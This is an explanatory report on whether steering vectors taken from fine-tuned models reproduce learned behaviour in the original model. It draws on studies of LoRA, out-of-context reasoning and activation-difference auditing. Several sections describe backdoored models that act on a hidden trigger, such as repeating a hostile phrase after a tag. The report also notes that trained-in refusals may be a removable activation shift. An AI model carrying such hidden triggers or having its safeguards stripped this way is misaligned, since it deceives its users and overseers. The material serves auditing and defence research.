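# Does fine-tuning leave directions in activation space that also work in the original model?

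## Directions in activation space and what it means for one to transfer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that change during training and stay fixed while the model runs. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, which yields a model that can only continue documents. They then train it on smaller, chosen datasets to answer questions, decline certain requests or write in a particular style. This further training of an existing model is called fine-tuning.

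Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and therefore its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on its way to a prediction. When the training data is narrow enough, part of the change in activations is nearly the same for every input, as if one fixed list of numbers had been added to them. Researchers can add that list to the original model's activations and see whether the learned behaviour appears without fine-tuning. If it does, auditors can compare the two versions of the model to learn something about what the fine-tuning taught, and can test what they find. It would also mean that the caution a developer trained into a model may amount to a shift that anyone with access to the model's internals can add or remove.

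### Layers, the residual stream and fine-tuning

Inside the model each token becomes a vector, which here is just an ordered list of numbers, several thousand of them in a mid-sized model. The vector passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part overwrites what it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on, so Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write a layer as a sum (leaving out some rescaling steps):

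h after the layer = h before the layer + attention update + MLP update

The running vector h is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An experimenter can add a vector to h in the same way, and the later layers will process it along with the rest of h.

The two main forms of fine-tuning are full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the existing weights fixed and trains a low-rank matrix to add to them. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B has only a few columns and A only a few rows. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million for full fine-tuning. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) report in *From Weights to Activations* that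 LoRA matches or beats full fine-tuning on many tasks. But models with equal scores can still differ internally. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures, so an experiment on a LoRA fine-tune is weak evidence about a full fine-tune on the same data.

### Concepts as directions

A direction is a fixed vector in activation space, ignoring its length, so (1, 3, 0) and (2, 6, 0) are the same direction. Much of the expectation that a learned behaviour corresponds to a direction comes from word vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) starts from Mikolov and colleagues' 2013 finding that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Adding one fixed male-to-female vector to "king" should therefore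 give a vector close to the one for "queen".

The general form of this idea is the linear representation hypothesis. As Barez and colleagues state it, a concept corresponds to a direction that can be used in two ways. The dot product of the direction with an activation (multiply matching coordinates, then sum) measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of the direction to the activation pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. In a well-known example, researchers strengthened a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote more about the bridge.

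The strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts are represented as directions, is false. Days of the week, for instance, lie on a circle in some language models. The weak version, that some concepts are represented as directions, is hard to doubt but doesn't guarantee that the next concept someone looks for will be. Even word arithmetic works inconsistently. Lee and colleagues note that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of the items on one analogy test but under 30% on a larger one. Results also depend heavily on choosing the right concept. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear readout distinguished white pieces from black with only 62–75% accuracy, but "mine" from "yours" with 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only relative to a model, a place inside it, a definition of the concept and a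 dataset. Claims about fine-tuning need to specify at least these four things.

### The difference vector

Here, the *original model* is the model as it was just before the fine-tuning in question. Many papers call this the "base model", but they use that term for different kinds of model. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a chat model that already refuses harmful requests. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) uses it for a pretrained model, trained only to predict text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses it both ways. The ambiguity matters because a vector that works in a chat-trained "base" may depend on habits the model learned in chat training, which a pretrained model doesn't have.

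To get the difference vector, run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text, subtract the activations at the same layer and average:

v = mean over prompts of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

Steering then means adding a scaled vector to a model's activations while it runs, with the weights left alone:

h becomes h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Here is the whole procedure with invented activations of three numbers each.

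| | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | (1, 2, 0) | (2, 4, 1) | (1, 2, 1) |
| Prompt B | (3, 0, 1) | (4, 4, 0) | (1, 4, −1) |
| Mean, v | | | (1, 3, 0) |

Suppose a third prompt gives the activation (0, 1, 2) in the original model. Steering with α = 1 changes it to (1, 4, 2), and with α = 2 to (2, 7, 2). The later layers then compute from the steered activation.

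The third coordinate rose on prompt A and fell on prompt B, so it vanished from v. The method has this limit whenever fine-tuning shifts the model one way on some inputs and the opposite way on others, because v cannot capture that part of the change. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) covers several datasets whose individual activation differences were about equally long but whose averages differed widely in length, because differences that point in different directions cancel. A change of weights can act like an added vector, but *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) also proves that steering and fine-tuning can express different functions.

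A pair of models also has more than one difference vector, because the vector depends on the choice of text and token positions. Cao and colleagues average over all the tokens of a prompt and then over prompts, which stops long prompts from dominating. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measure at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Minder and colleagues use the first five tokens of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) notes that researchers also get steering vectors without comparing two models, by contrasting a single model's activations on different datasets or by learning the vectors through gradient descent.

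Two other interventions are ablation and patching. Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along a direction, by subtracting (h·v / v·v) v. For the fine-tuned model on prompt A, h·v is 14 and v·v is 10, so ablation subtracts 1.4v and leaves (0.6, −0.2, 1). This removes more than fine-tuning added, because the original model's activation on the same prompt already had a part along v, equal to 0.7v. Blank and colleagues therefore add the original model's part back, which in this example gives (1.3, 1.9, 1) and undoes only the change fine-tuning made along v. Patching replaces activations in one run with those from another run or another model, input by input. It can carry over everything that averaging discards, so a success with patching does not show that one fixed direction would have been enough.

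### Four different claims

"This direction captures the fine-tuning" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them often passes as evidence for another.

It can mean that the change is *readable*, so that someone who inspects the activations can tell what the training was about. To test this, researchers can give a reader the difference vector, perhaps decoded into related words, and ask for a description of the training data without showing it. Minder and colleagues used an AI agent as the reader, and it identified the subject of the training much more often than an agent that could only chat with the models. They also steered the fine-tuned model with the difference vector and got text resembling the training data. But that model had already learned the material, so the result doesn't show what the vector would do in the original model.

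It can mean that the direction is *necessary* in the fine-tuned model. To test this, researchers ablate the direction, or use the gentler swap, and check whether the behaviour goes away. Blank and colleagues fine-tuned models on lists of numbers that gave them odd preferences, such as a fondness for cats, and the swap removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. A negative result is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a model may hold redundant copies of the same information, so the behaviour can survive ablation even if the direction contributed to it.

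Transfer can mean that the direction is *sufficient* in the original model, which is the sense used in this report's question. The test is whether steering the original model with the vector produces the learned behaviour. Blank and colleagues also ran this test. Steering raised preferences significantly, though in Qwen2.5-7B, one of their two models, it had less effect than fine-tuning for cats. A vector can also work in the fine-tuned model but fail in the original. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* reports an example involving backtracking, where a model stops and reconsiders a step in its reasoning. A vector computed from the pretrained model's activations triggered backtracking in the reasoning-tuned model about as well as one computed from the tuned model itself, but neither vector triggered it in the pretrained model. Apparently the direction already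 existed before fine-tuning, which added the mechanism that acts on it.

Finally, it can mean that the direction works in *other models* that weren't used to produce it. The direct test is to steer such a model with the vector, but separately trained models may differ in width and generally represent concepts differently, so an experimenter may first need to translate the vector. Blank and colleagues tested transfer between models indirectly. They steered each model with its own vector for a trait and checked whether that helped it predict text that another model had written under the influence of the same trait. The vectors reliably helped a model predict its own text. They helped less with another model's text, and steering OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's number lists.

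### Controls

Suppose a sufficiency test comes out positive. Several dull explanations are still available.

Perhaps any push of that size would have had the same effect. The standard check is to steer with random vectors of equal length. This check matters because Cao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random vectors could weaken a model's refusals. But a random vector can also be too weak a control. Minder and colleagues argue that in a space of thousands of dimensions, it may fall mostly where the later layers are insensitive. In a replacement test on fine-tuned models, their control was the difference between two of the model's own activations, taken at random points in ordinary chat text.

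Fine-tuning on any data might produce a similar vector, so the control is a harmless fine-tune with the same format but different content. Blank and colleagues trained models on number lists from a teacher with no special preference, then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting shift and each trait's vector (1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular). The similarity stayed near 0.1 for these models but rose steadily for models trained on lists from a teacher with a preference.

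A vector that passes both checks may still control something other than what its makers intended. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from multiple-choice questions about whether some conduct is taboo, normal or expected, then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the answer letters. Under all five reassignments, the vectors pushed the model more strongly towards the old letters (3.0 to 4.1 on the paper's log-likelihood scale) than towards the intended meanings (−1.0 to 2.2). On another dataset of moral judgements, the vectors did follow the meaning. Tests that use only the original lettering cannot detect this problem.

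Strong steering can make a model's text incoherent, and a crude scoring rule may count that as a change in behaviour. Cao and colleagues guard against this by counting a harmful answer only if a judge model also rates it coherent. The steering strength also needs checking, because α = 1 is the average size of the shift that fine-tuning made. One of the controls in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) scales a steering vector to the size of the activation change it should stand in for. If a difference vector works only at many times its natural size, the original model can evidently produce the behaviour, but it is much less clear that fine-tuning brought it about in the same way.

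## How a change of weights can act like an added vector

The simplest case in which fine-tuning and steering can coincide is a LoRA of rank one. Its matrix B has a single column, b, and its matrix A has a single row, a, so the weight matrix W becomes W + baᵀ. Where the layer used to compute Wx for an input x, it now computes

(W + baᵀ)x = Wx + b(a·x)

The extra term always lies along b. The input only affects the number a·x, which sets how much of b the layer adds and with which sign. A LoRA of higher rank adds several such terms, each with its own a and b. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls this conditional steering, because the rows of A set the strengths and the columns of B are the steering directions. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write an ordinary steering vector as a change to a layer's bias, the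 constant that the layer adds whatever its input. So the less a·x varies between inputs, the more a rank-one LoRA acts like an ordinary steering vector.

### Constant and gated updates

Here are two invented updates with the same b = (1, 3, 0) but different a. The first coordinate of the input is 10 on every prompt. The third is zero unless the prompt contains a trigger, such as a code word.

| | Input x | a·x for a = (0.1, 0.02, 0) | a·x for a = (0, 0.01, 0.2) |
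|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt 1 | (10, 1, 0) | 1.02 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary prompt 2 | (10, −1, 0) | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Ordinary prompt 3 | (10, 3, 0) | 1.06 | 0.03 |
| Mean of the three | (10, 1, 0) | 1.02 | 0.01 |
| Prompt with trigger | (10, 1, 5) | 1.02 | 1.01 |

The first update adds roughly b on every input, so it is a constant steering vector. The second adds almost nothing until the trigger appears and then adds b, so it is a gated steering vector.

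Suppose an auditor who doesn't know the trigger computes the difference vector on the three ordinary prompts. If only this layer has changed, the difference at its output is b(a·x) on each prompt, and the average is b(a·μ), where μ is the mean input. For the constant update, the average is (1.02, 3.06, 0), which is b with an error of 2%. For the gated update, it is (0.01, 0.03, 0), a hundredth of b. Even if one prompt in a hundred contained the trigger, the gated update's average would only rise to about 0.02b.

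In this toy example, the auditor could recover b by multiplying the tiny vector by 100. A real fine-tune changes many matrices at once, each with small effects that depend on the input, and a hundredth of b would probably be hard to distinguish from them. Averaging over triggered prompts does recover b, but adding b to the original model produces the triggered behaviour on every prompt, since nothing in the original model computes a·x.

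Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, trained three small models to follow instructions normally after one tag and to repeat a hostile phrase after another. Their adapter makes the gating explicit by keeping only the few terms with the largest a·x at each token. In each model they found a set of (a, b) pairs whose removal eliminated the backdoor on at least 99.9% of held-out triggered prompts. The same pairs could also produce the backdoor with the rest of the adapter switched off. Because this second test keeps every b together with its a, it tests whether the gated update as a whole is sufficient, not what the directions would do alone.

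The value of a·x need not be nearly constant, but it is less surprising than it seems when it is. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, measured how closely the change on each input aligned with the average change. Across 17 knowledge and reasoning tasks, the mean cosine similarity was 0.91 for trained LoRAs and 0.84 for LoRAs with random weights. This is probably because activations on different inputs share a large component, which almost any fixed matrix will turn into a shared shift. Aligned changes are therefore weak evidence that training taught the model a constant vector. Testing whether the shared shift produces the behaviour requires an intervention.

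### Out-of-context reasoning

In out-of-context reasoning, a fine-tuned model uses a fact that its training examples imply but never state. For example, a model trained to pick gambles may describe itself as fond of risk, although no training example mentions its attitude to risk. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* found that in several cases adding a constant vector is enough to produce this behavior, even though it looks like sophisticated inference.

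The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a chat model, on four tasks from earlier work. In the risk task, the model chose between a safe option and a gamble, such as a meme certain to get 100 likes and one that would get either 1,000 or none. The researchers then tested whether it described its own risk preferences correctly. An earlier write-up, *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, gives the size of the risk dataset as only 288 questions. In the location task, the model learned distances and compass directions from "City 12345" to real cities, then had to name the hidden city and answer questions about it. In the function task, it learned inputs and outputs of a numerical function with a meaningless six-letter name, then had to describe the function. The fourth task was a backdoor version of the risk task.

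The team put LoRA adapters on the MLPs, either in every layer or in only one. One layer was usually enough, and it worked clearly better on the location and function tasks, where the all-layer adapters showed almost no out-of-context reasoning, probably because they overfit the training set. The evidence for a constant vector therefore comes mostly from single-layer adapters, and it is weaker for the more usual kind of LoRA, which has adapters throughout the model.

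To see what an adapter had learned, the researchers collected the vectors it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value. This is informative because the adapters had rank 64, so they could have written in 64 independent directions but used essentially one. A rank-one adapter would always give this result, since every vector it adds is a multiple of b. The absolute value of cosine similarity ignores both length and sign, so this measurement cannot distinguish a constant update from a gated one.

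The researchers therefore extracted one vector from each adapter. They used either the average of the vectors it added, each scaled to unit length, or the first principal component of those vectors, the direction along which they vary most. They set the extracted vector's length to that of the adapter's typical output and added it to the original model whatever the input. On the function task, the extracted vectors matched the LoRA in early layers, but overall their results varied more and they generalised worse. A constant vector evidently produces much of the effect, and some of the rest may come from how a·x varies.

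They also trained a vector directly by gradient descent. On the three tasks without a backdoor, this vector did as well as the LoRA or better. This result tests sufficiency, because the vector was only ever added to the original model. But on the location and function tasks, the researchers added the vector only at the tokens of the code name, so they supplied the gate in the derivation above by hand. On the risk task they also added it at a fixed position, the last token before the answer, but every prompt has that position.

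When "City 12345" stands for London, the obvious vector to try is the activation for "London" minus the activation for the code name. Such vectors also worked in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity to them. On the function task, training runs with different random seeds produced vectors quite unlike one another. In the interim report on the risk task, the trained vector and the one extracted from the LoRA had a similarity of only about 0.5. The researchers hypothesize that the original model already represents the concept, and that LoRA and the trained vector both push activations towards that representation. If so, many different vectors must be able to do this, and two vectors with low similarity can still have the same effect.

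In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the approach on the risk task with a smaller model. They also extended it to two new behaviours with larger models, writing insecure code and playing a word game in which the model tries to make its partner say a secret word. They used a rank-one LoRA on one layer, then replaced it with a single vector. The scores are the share of answers in which the model correctly described what it had learned to do.

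| | Risky choices | Insecure code | Word game, "ring" | Word game, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one LoRA | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the LoRA | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The extracted vectors recovered at least 89% of the LoRA's score in every column. As a control, Bozoukov and colleagues steered with vectors from the risk task and asked about code, and the score was about 0.2. With code vectors and questions about risk, it was about 0.1. The effect therefore depends on which task the vectors came from.

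### Conditional behaviour from a constant vector

Adding the same vector to every prompt can produce a backdoor, even though a backdoor seems to require an update that acts only when the trigger is present. In the fourth task of *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, the model had to gamble when a trigger was present and play safe otherwise. The researchers trained a single vector and added it to the last token whether or not the trigger was there. With the vector added, the model chose correctly on almost 100% of new examples of the same kind.

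The researchers tentatively explain this through attention. The model compares each token's query vector with the key vectors of earlier tokens, and where query and key match well, the token takes in the corresponding value vector. Suppose the trigger's value vector happens to point towards risk. A constant vector can then push the last token towards risk by shifting its query to match the trigger's key, but only when the trigger is present. Consistent with this explanation, the backdoor stopped working when the researchers patched the original model's queries into the steered model at every layer.

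An MLP could do something similar. If a unit outputs max(0, s − 5), and the trigger and steering vector each add 3 to s, either one alone leaves the output at 0, but both together raise it to 1. More generally, Gröger and colleagues state that adding a small fixed vector b has a first-order effect of J(h)b on later layers, where J(h) is the matrix of derivatives of those layers at activation h. Because J(h) varies with the input, the same vector can have different effects on different inputs.

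So an update that is the same for every input can still produce behaviour that depends on the input. In the risk task, however, neither the vectors nor the LoRAs taught the model to report that it had a backdoor, and both scored below the original model on such questions. Since the LoRAs failed too, this is weak evidence about vectors in particular. The interim report also describes a version of the task in which the model should behave normally without the trigger, instead of playing safe. Accuracy on new examples was much worse in that version.

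### When steering and fine-tuning can express the same function

The experiments so far concern particular tasks, while *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* offers a general account. In that paper, "steering" usually means adding a vector that a learned function computes from the activation, so the vector can change with the input. The paper's positive results therefore don't necessarily apply to fixed vectors.

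Many current models use an MLP of the form

MLP(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

Here φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates. Steering by adding a small Δh to the MLP's input changes W_g h by W_g Δh and W_u h by W_u Δh. Fine-tuning the three matrices slightly changes the same two products by (ΔW_g)h and (ΔW_u)h. If some Δh makes both pairs of changes equal, the interventions have the same effect to first order, except that fine-tuning also adds the term (ΔW_d)m. Steering at the MLP's output can supply that term. The paper recommends steering the residual stream after the whole layer, which can also cover changes in attention.

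The Δh that satisfies these equations generally depends on h. A fixed vector can replace it only where the required shift is about the same on all inputs, which generalizes the earlier condition on a·x. The equivalence also holds only for small changes and, according to the paper, may fail for large ones.

The paper's proposition on where the methods differ concerns a layer that computes x + WF(x), where F is a fixed nonlinear function. Fine-tuning W changes the part that depends on F(x) but leaves x alone. Linear steering after the layer transforms x and WF(x) together, so it cannot change one without the other. For example, let x be a single number, W = 1, and F be ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The original layer gives 2 for x = 1 and −1 for x = −1. Suppose the target outputs for these inputs are 3 and −2.

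- Fine-tuning gives x + αF(x). For x = −1 this is always −1, so the target is out of reach.
- Linear steering gives β(x + F(x)). The first target needs β = 1.5 and the second needs β = 2.
- A fixed vector adds the same c to both outputs, but the first target needs c = 1 and the second c = −1.
- Fine-tuning and linear steering together can give 2(x + 0.5F(x)), which is 3 for x = 1 and −2 for x = −1.

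The proposition holds F fixed. Full fine-tuning also changes F and everything before it, so the gap should be smaller in practice than in the example.

If the two methods are complementary, training both at once should help. Simply training them together barely did, because the weight update and the steering adapter learned overlapping directions. The researchers then forced the two into perpendicular subspaces. On nine combinations of model and task, this constrained version beat the better of its two components six times, by at most 2.3 percentage points, a gain it reached on two tasks with Llama-3.2-1B. But its LoRA component had only rank 8. A rank-16 LoRA alone, with slightly more trainable parameters than the joint method, nearly matched it on one of these two tasks (88.4% against 88.5%) and beat it on the other (64.3% against 59.3%). The proof that the methods express different functions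 is solid, but there is only modest evidence that real tasks benefit much from the difference.

The paper also tested fixed vectors, trained directly in place of the learned functions. Averaged over six tasks, their accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 points below that of full fine-tuning, depending on the model. Most individual gaps were small. The largest was on ListOps, where a model must evaluate long nested operations on lists. Qwen3 4B scored 65.3% on it with fixed vectors and 77.1% with full fine-tuning. The answer in ListOps depends on the exact structure of the input, so with a fixed vector the original model has to do nearly all of the computation.

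### What the theory predicts about transfer

If a fine-tune has mostly added a constant shift, that shift should work in the original model at about its natural size. Gröger and colleagues tested this on 18 models by splitting each LoRA update exactly into two parts:

ΔWx = ΔWμ + ΔW(x − μ)

The first part is the same for every input, and the second averages to zero. Keeping only the constant part amounts to steering the original model with one fixed vector at each adapted matrix. This preserved 85% of the LoRA's gain on the 17 tasks and 86% on nine further behaviours, such as answering in a given language. But the constant part was not necessary for most of the gain on the tasks. Removing it left 61% of that gain, and two other ways of removing it left 75% and 84%.

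This is strong evidence that constant shifts transfer easily, but only under a broad definition of "a direction". The LoRAs covered every linear projection in every layer, so the constant part consists of many vectors acting together. Training one vector per layer directly also worked, with a mean accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. The evidence is weaker for fine-tuning beyond LoRA. When the researchers trained the same updates without the low-rank constraint, the constant part alone kept 69% of the gain on traits, down from 87%. For full fine-tuning, they could measure only that changes on different inputs were similarly aligned, and they did not test the constant part by itself.

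The constant part of the shift can keep most of the gain even when the learned behaviour depends on the input, which contradicts the simplest version of the prediction that transfer gets worse as this dependence grows. On behaviours such as returning the last word of the input, where the correct answer changes with every prompt, the constant part kept 92% of the gain. The original model can already find a last word, so the shift only has to make it do so. The constant part still kept 74% on arbitrary letter ciphers and lookup tables, which no model could know in advance. Gröger and colleagues suggest that vectors can store the table while the original model provides the ability to look things up in it.

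A better prediction is that transfer fails when the original model lacks the computation that the shift relies on. The published pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B fit this prediction. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a LoRA could teach the model to write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, but trained constant vectors worked for only 7 or 8, and the constant part of the LoRA worked for none. After 105 billion tokens, the constant part alone worked for 37 to 40. The early LoRA had apparently added computation that the model later acquired in pretraining.

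The theory also makes a prediction about strength. Across the nine behaviours, a trained vector kept at least half its effect when scaled to between 0.61 and 1.86 times its learned size, so a vector that works only at far more than its natural size is probably not what the fine-tuning used. Reasoning may be such a case. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) suggests that adding the same vector at every token may limit performance, and in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), steering with directions from a LoRA had noticeable effects only at more than 50 times normal activation size.

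For backdoors, the prediction depends on whether the original model or the weight update detects the trigger. If the original model's attention can detect it once a constant vector is present, as in the risk task, then the difference vector should appear on ordinary text, and adding it to the original model should reproduce the backdoor, including its dependence on the trigger. If the update itself detects the trigger, there will be almost no difference on ordinary text, and a vector taken from triggered prompts will make the original model behave as if the trigger were always there.

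## Reading a fine-tune from the difference between two models

Anyone who has both versions of a model can compute a difference vector without knowing what the fine-tuning was for. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that this vector is often enough to work out the subject of the training, even when both models are run on random web pages. Its method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), directly tests whether a fine-tune is readable.

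### How the Activation Difference Lens works

The researchers run both models on 10,000 passages of web text and record the residual stream at a middle layer of each. For each of the first five token positions j, they subtract one model's activations from the other's and average over passages to get a difference vector, v_j.

The passages have little in common with one another or with the training data, so the average mostly keeps constant updates, which fine-tuning adds on every input, and largely misses gated ones, which appear only on certain inputs.

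The next step is to translate each vector into words, mainly with Patchscope, a tool introduced by Ghandeharioun and colleagues in 2024. It uses a prompt whose lines each repeat a word, such as "hello → hello", and which ends with a lone question mark. A model that has picked up the pattern tends to repeat whatever its activation at the question mark represents. The experimenter replaces that activation with a scaled v_j and checks which next tokens the model assigns the highest probability. If v_j resembles the model's activation for "cake", then "cake" should be among them.

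The words in the prompt can leak into the result, so the researchers use three prompts with different words and keep only the tokens that rank fairly high in all three. They also don't know the right scale for v_j in advance, so they try 30 and have a language model choose the one that gives the largest coherent set of tokens.

The logit lens, a simpler tool that applies the model's output layer directly to v_j, gave similar but weaker results. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) extends the logit lens by first estimating how the original model's later layers would transform the vector, so that the words reflect its effect on the output.

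Finally, the researchers steer the fine-tuned model with v_j while it answers 20 ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model that was trained to love cats replies with "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving".

### Results on 33 model organisms

A model organism is a model that researchers have fine-tuned to have an odd or harmful trait. Minder and colleagues tested 33 of them, built from seven chat models of 1 to 32 billion parameters in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

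| Type | What the training taught | Organisms | Original models |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | Invented claims, for example that bakers should use frozen butter in cakes | 20 | Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 1.7B and 32B |
| Emergent misalignment | Bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, which also makes the model behave badly in other areas | 6 | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B |
| Number sequences | A love of cats, from lists of numbers | 1 | Qwen2.5 7B |
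| Taboo game | Giving hints about a secret word without saying it | 6 | Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 9B |

For each type and model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training at the best of the five positions. For one model trained on risky financial advice, the list included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Steered answers were also much closer in meaning to the training data than unsteered ones, as measured by a separate model that turns texts into vectors. (The cat model was not part of this comparison, since its training data consisted of numbers.)

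Another language model, given a description of the training, judged which tokens were relevant. Judges from three companies agreed only moderately about individual tokens, and the one used for the main figures marked the most tokens as relevant. But with every judge, difference vectors gave many more relevant tokens than the average activations of either model alone.

To test whether this information is useful, the team built an interpretability agent from GPT-5. It received the decoded tokens and the steered answers, could ask both models a few questions, and then had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. A competing agent received only unsteered answers but could ask up to 50 questions. A grader that knew the true purpose scored the descriptions from 1 (nothing correct) to 5.

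| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The advantage comes mainly from the differences, not the agent's skill. With a weaker version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before answering, the chat-only agent's success rate fell to 12%, while the agent given the differences reached 97%. The researchers ran this comparison only once.

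A grade of 2 requires little, though. An agent could earn it on a false-fact organism by naming the rough subject, and on an emergent misalignment organism by mentioning medicine without noticing that the advice was bad. Given only the differences, the agent reliably noticed harmful training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six misaligned models. ADL seems better at finding the subject of the training data than at finding harm, which an auditor would usually care about more.

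The trace is robust in other respects. It was slightly stronger after full fine-tuning than after LoRA, so it isn't a side effect of low-rank updates. It was weaker at later positions but still present over a hundred tokens into a passage. The agent did about equally well on false-fact organisms when the researchers subtracted the activations of the pretrained model instead of the chat model, even though that difference includes the effects of all the chat training as well as the narrow fine-tuning.

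### Steering the fine-tuned model does not show transfer

The researchers steered at roughly the greatest strength that left the text coherent, so the steered answers show which way the vector points, but not how much it contributes at its natural size. The answers also don't show what the vector would do in the original model, because the researchers steered the fine-tuned model, which had already learned the material.

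One of the researchers gave a partial answer in a comment on the forum version of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, posted in September 2025. In some early experiments, the team had also steered the original model. It began to produce "scientific" documents about baking cakes, but without the false facts, so apparently only the subject and style transferred.

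This is an informal remark without figures, so it is weak evidence. It fits the idea that a constant shift works only if the original model already has what the shift relies on. A chat model has learned what a scientific document about cakes looks like, but it has not learned the claim about frozen butter. Researchers have since run proper sufficiency tests on two other kinds of model organism in this study, the cat lover and the misaligned models.

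### The overfitting explanation

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. Every document in the cake dataset is about cakes, so a model can lower its training loss by representing "cake" for every input. The dataset has no text on other topics, where doing this could raise the loss.

If this is right, removing the shift should make the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting ordinary text. The researchers tested this on three models and three false facts, using the swap described earlier to undo only the change along v_j.

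Loss on the training documents rose in all three models, far more than with swaps along control vectors. On ordinary text, loss fell for Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, as predicted. It rose slightly for Gemma 3 1B, but no more than with the control vectors. The researchers think the fine-tuned Gemma differed so much from the original model that any swap disrupted it.

The researchers measured loss rather than belief, so the test shows that the vector helps the model predict the training documents, but not that the model needs the vector to believe the false facts.

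Another experiment suggests that the shift isn't tied to one set of directions. The team repeated the fine-tuning while removing the activations' components along all five difference vectors at every step. The trace became only modestly weaker, though it should have disappeared if the model had needed those directions. The agent's performance changed noticeably in just one of three models. The model probably learned other directions with a similar effect, as in the out-of-context reasoning experiments, where vectors with low similarity had the same effect.

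A commenter on the forum post asked whether the shift was the same in every context or depended on the input. The researcher replied that it must be mostly independent of context, since it still appears after averaging over 10,000 unrelated passages. The average differences at different positions also pointed in similar directions, except at the first token, where activations are unusually large. Averaging shows that a shared component exists, but the answer is incomplete because the average gives little information about how much of the change on each passage lies outside that component.

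The commenter also asked how many dimensions the change occupied. According to the reply, the team found the effect by looking for the main directions of variation in the differences, and a single direction dominated. But that direction was mostly the difference at the first token, so it dominated partly because of the size of activations there.

### Mixing in ordinary data

The overfitting explanation also predicts that adding text on other subjects to the training set will shrink the trace, because a model that always represents "cake" will do worse on that text. Minder and colleagues added 0 to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text to the 40,000 false-fact documents.

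Mixing ordinary samples into the training data reduced the trace substantially, even at one sample for every ten false-fact documents. At one sample per document, no agent averaged a grade above 2. At two samples per document, steered text was about as far from the training data as unsteered text, although some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B. The swap along v_j also had only about half its earlier effect on the training loss, despite three times as many training steps.

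Mixing in ordinary text also weakened the models' belief in the false facts. The researchers measured belief with a score that combines multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a task where the model reads a true and a false account and picks the more plausible one. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of ordinary text removed the trace but also lowered the score. The score fell much less in the other two models. Training Qwen3 1.7B on fewer documents also weakened both the trace and the belief.

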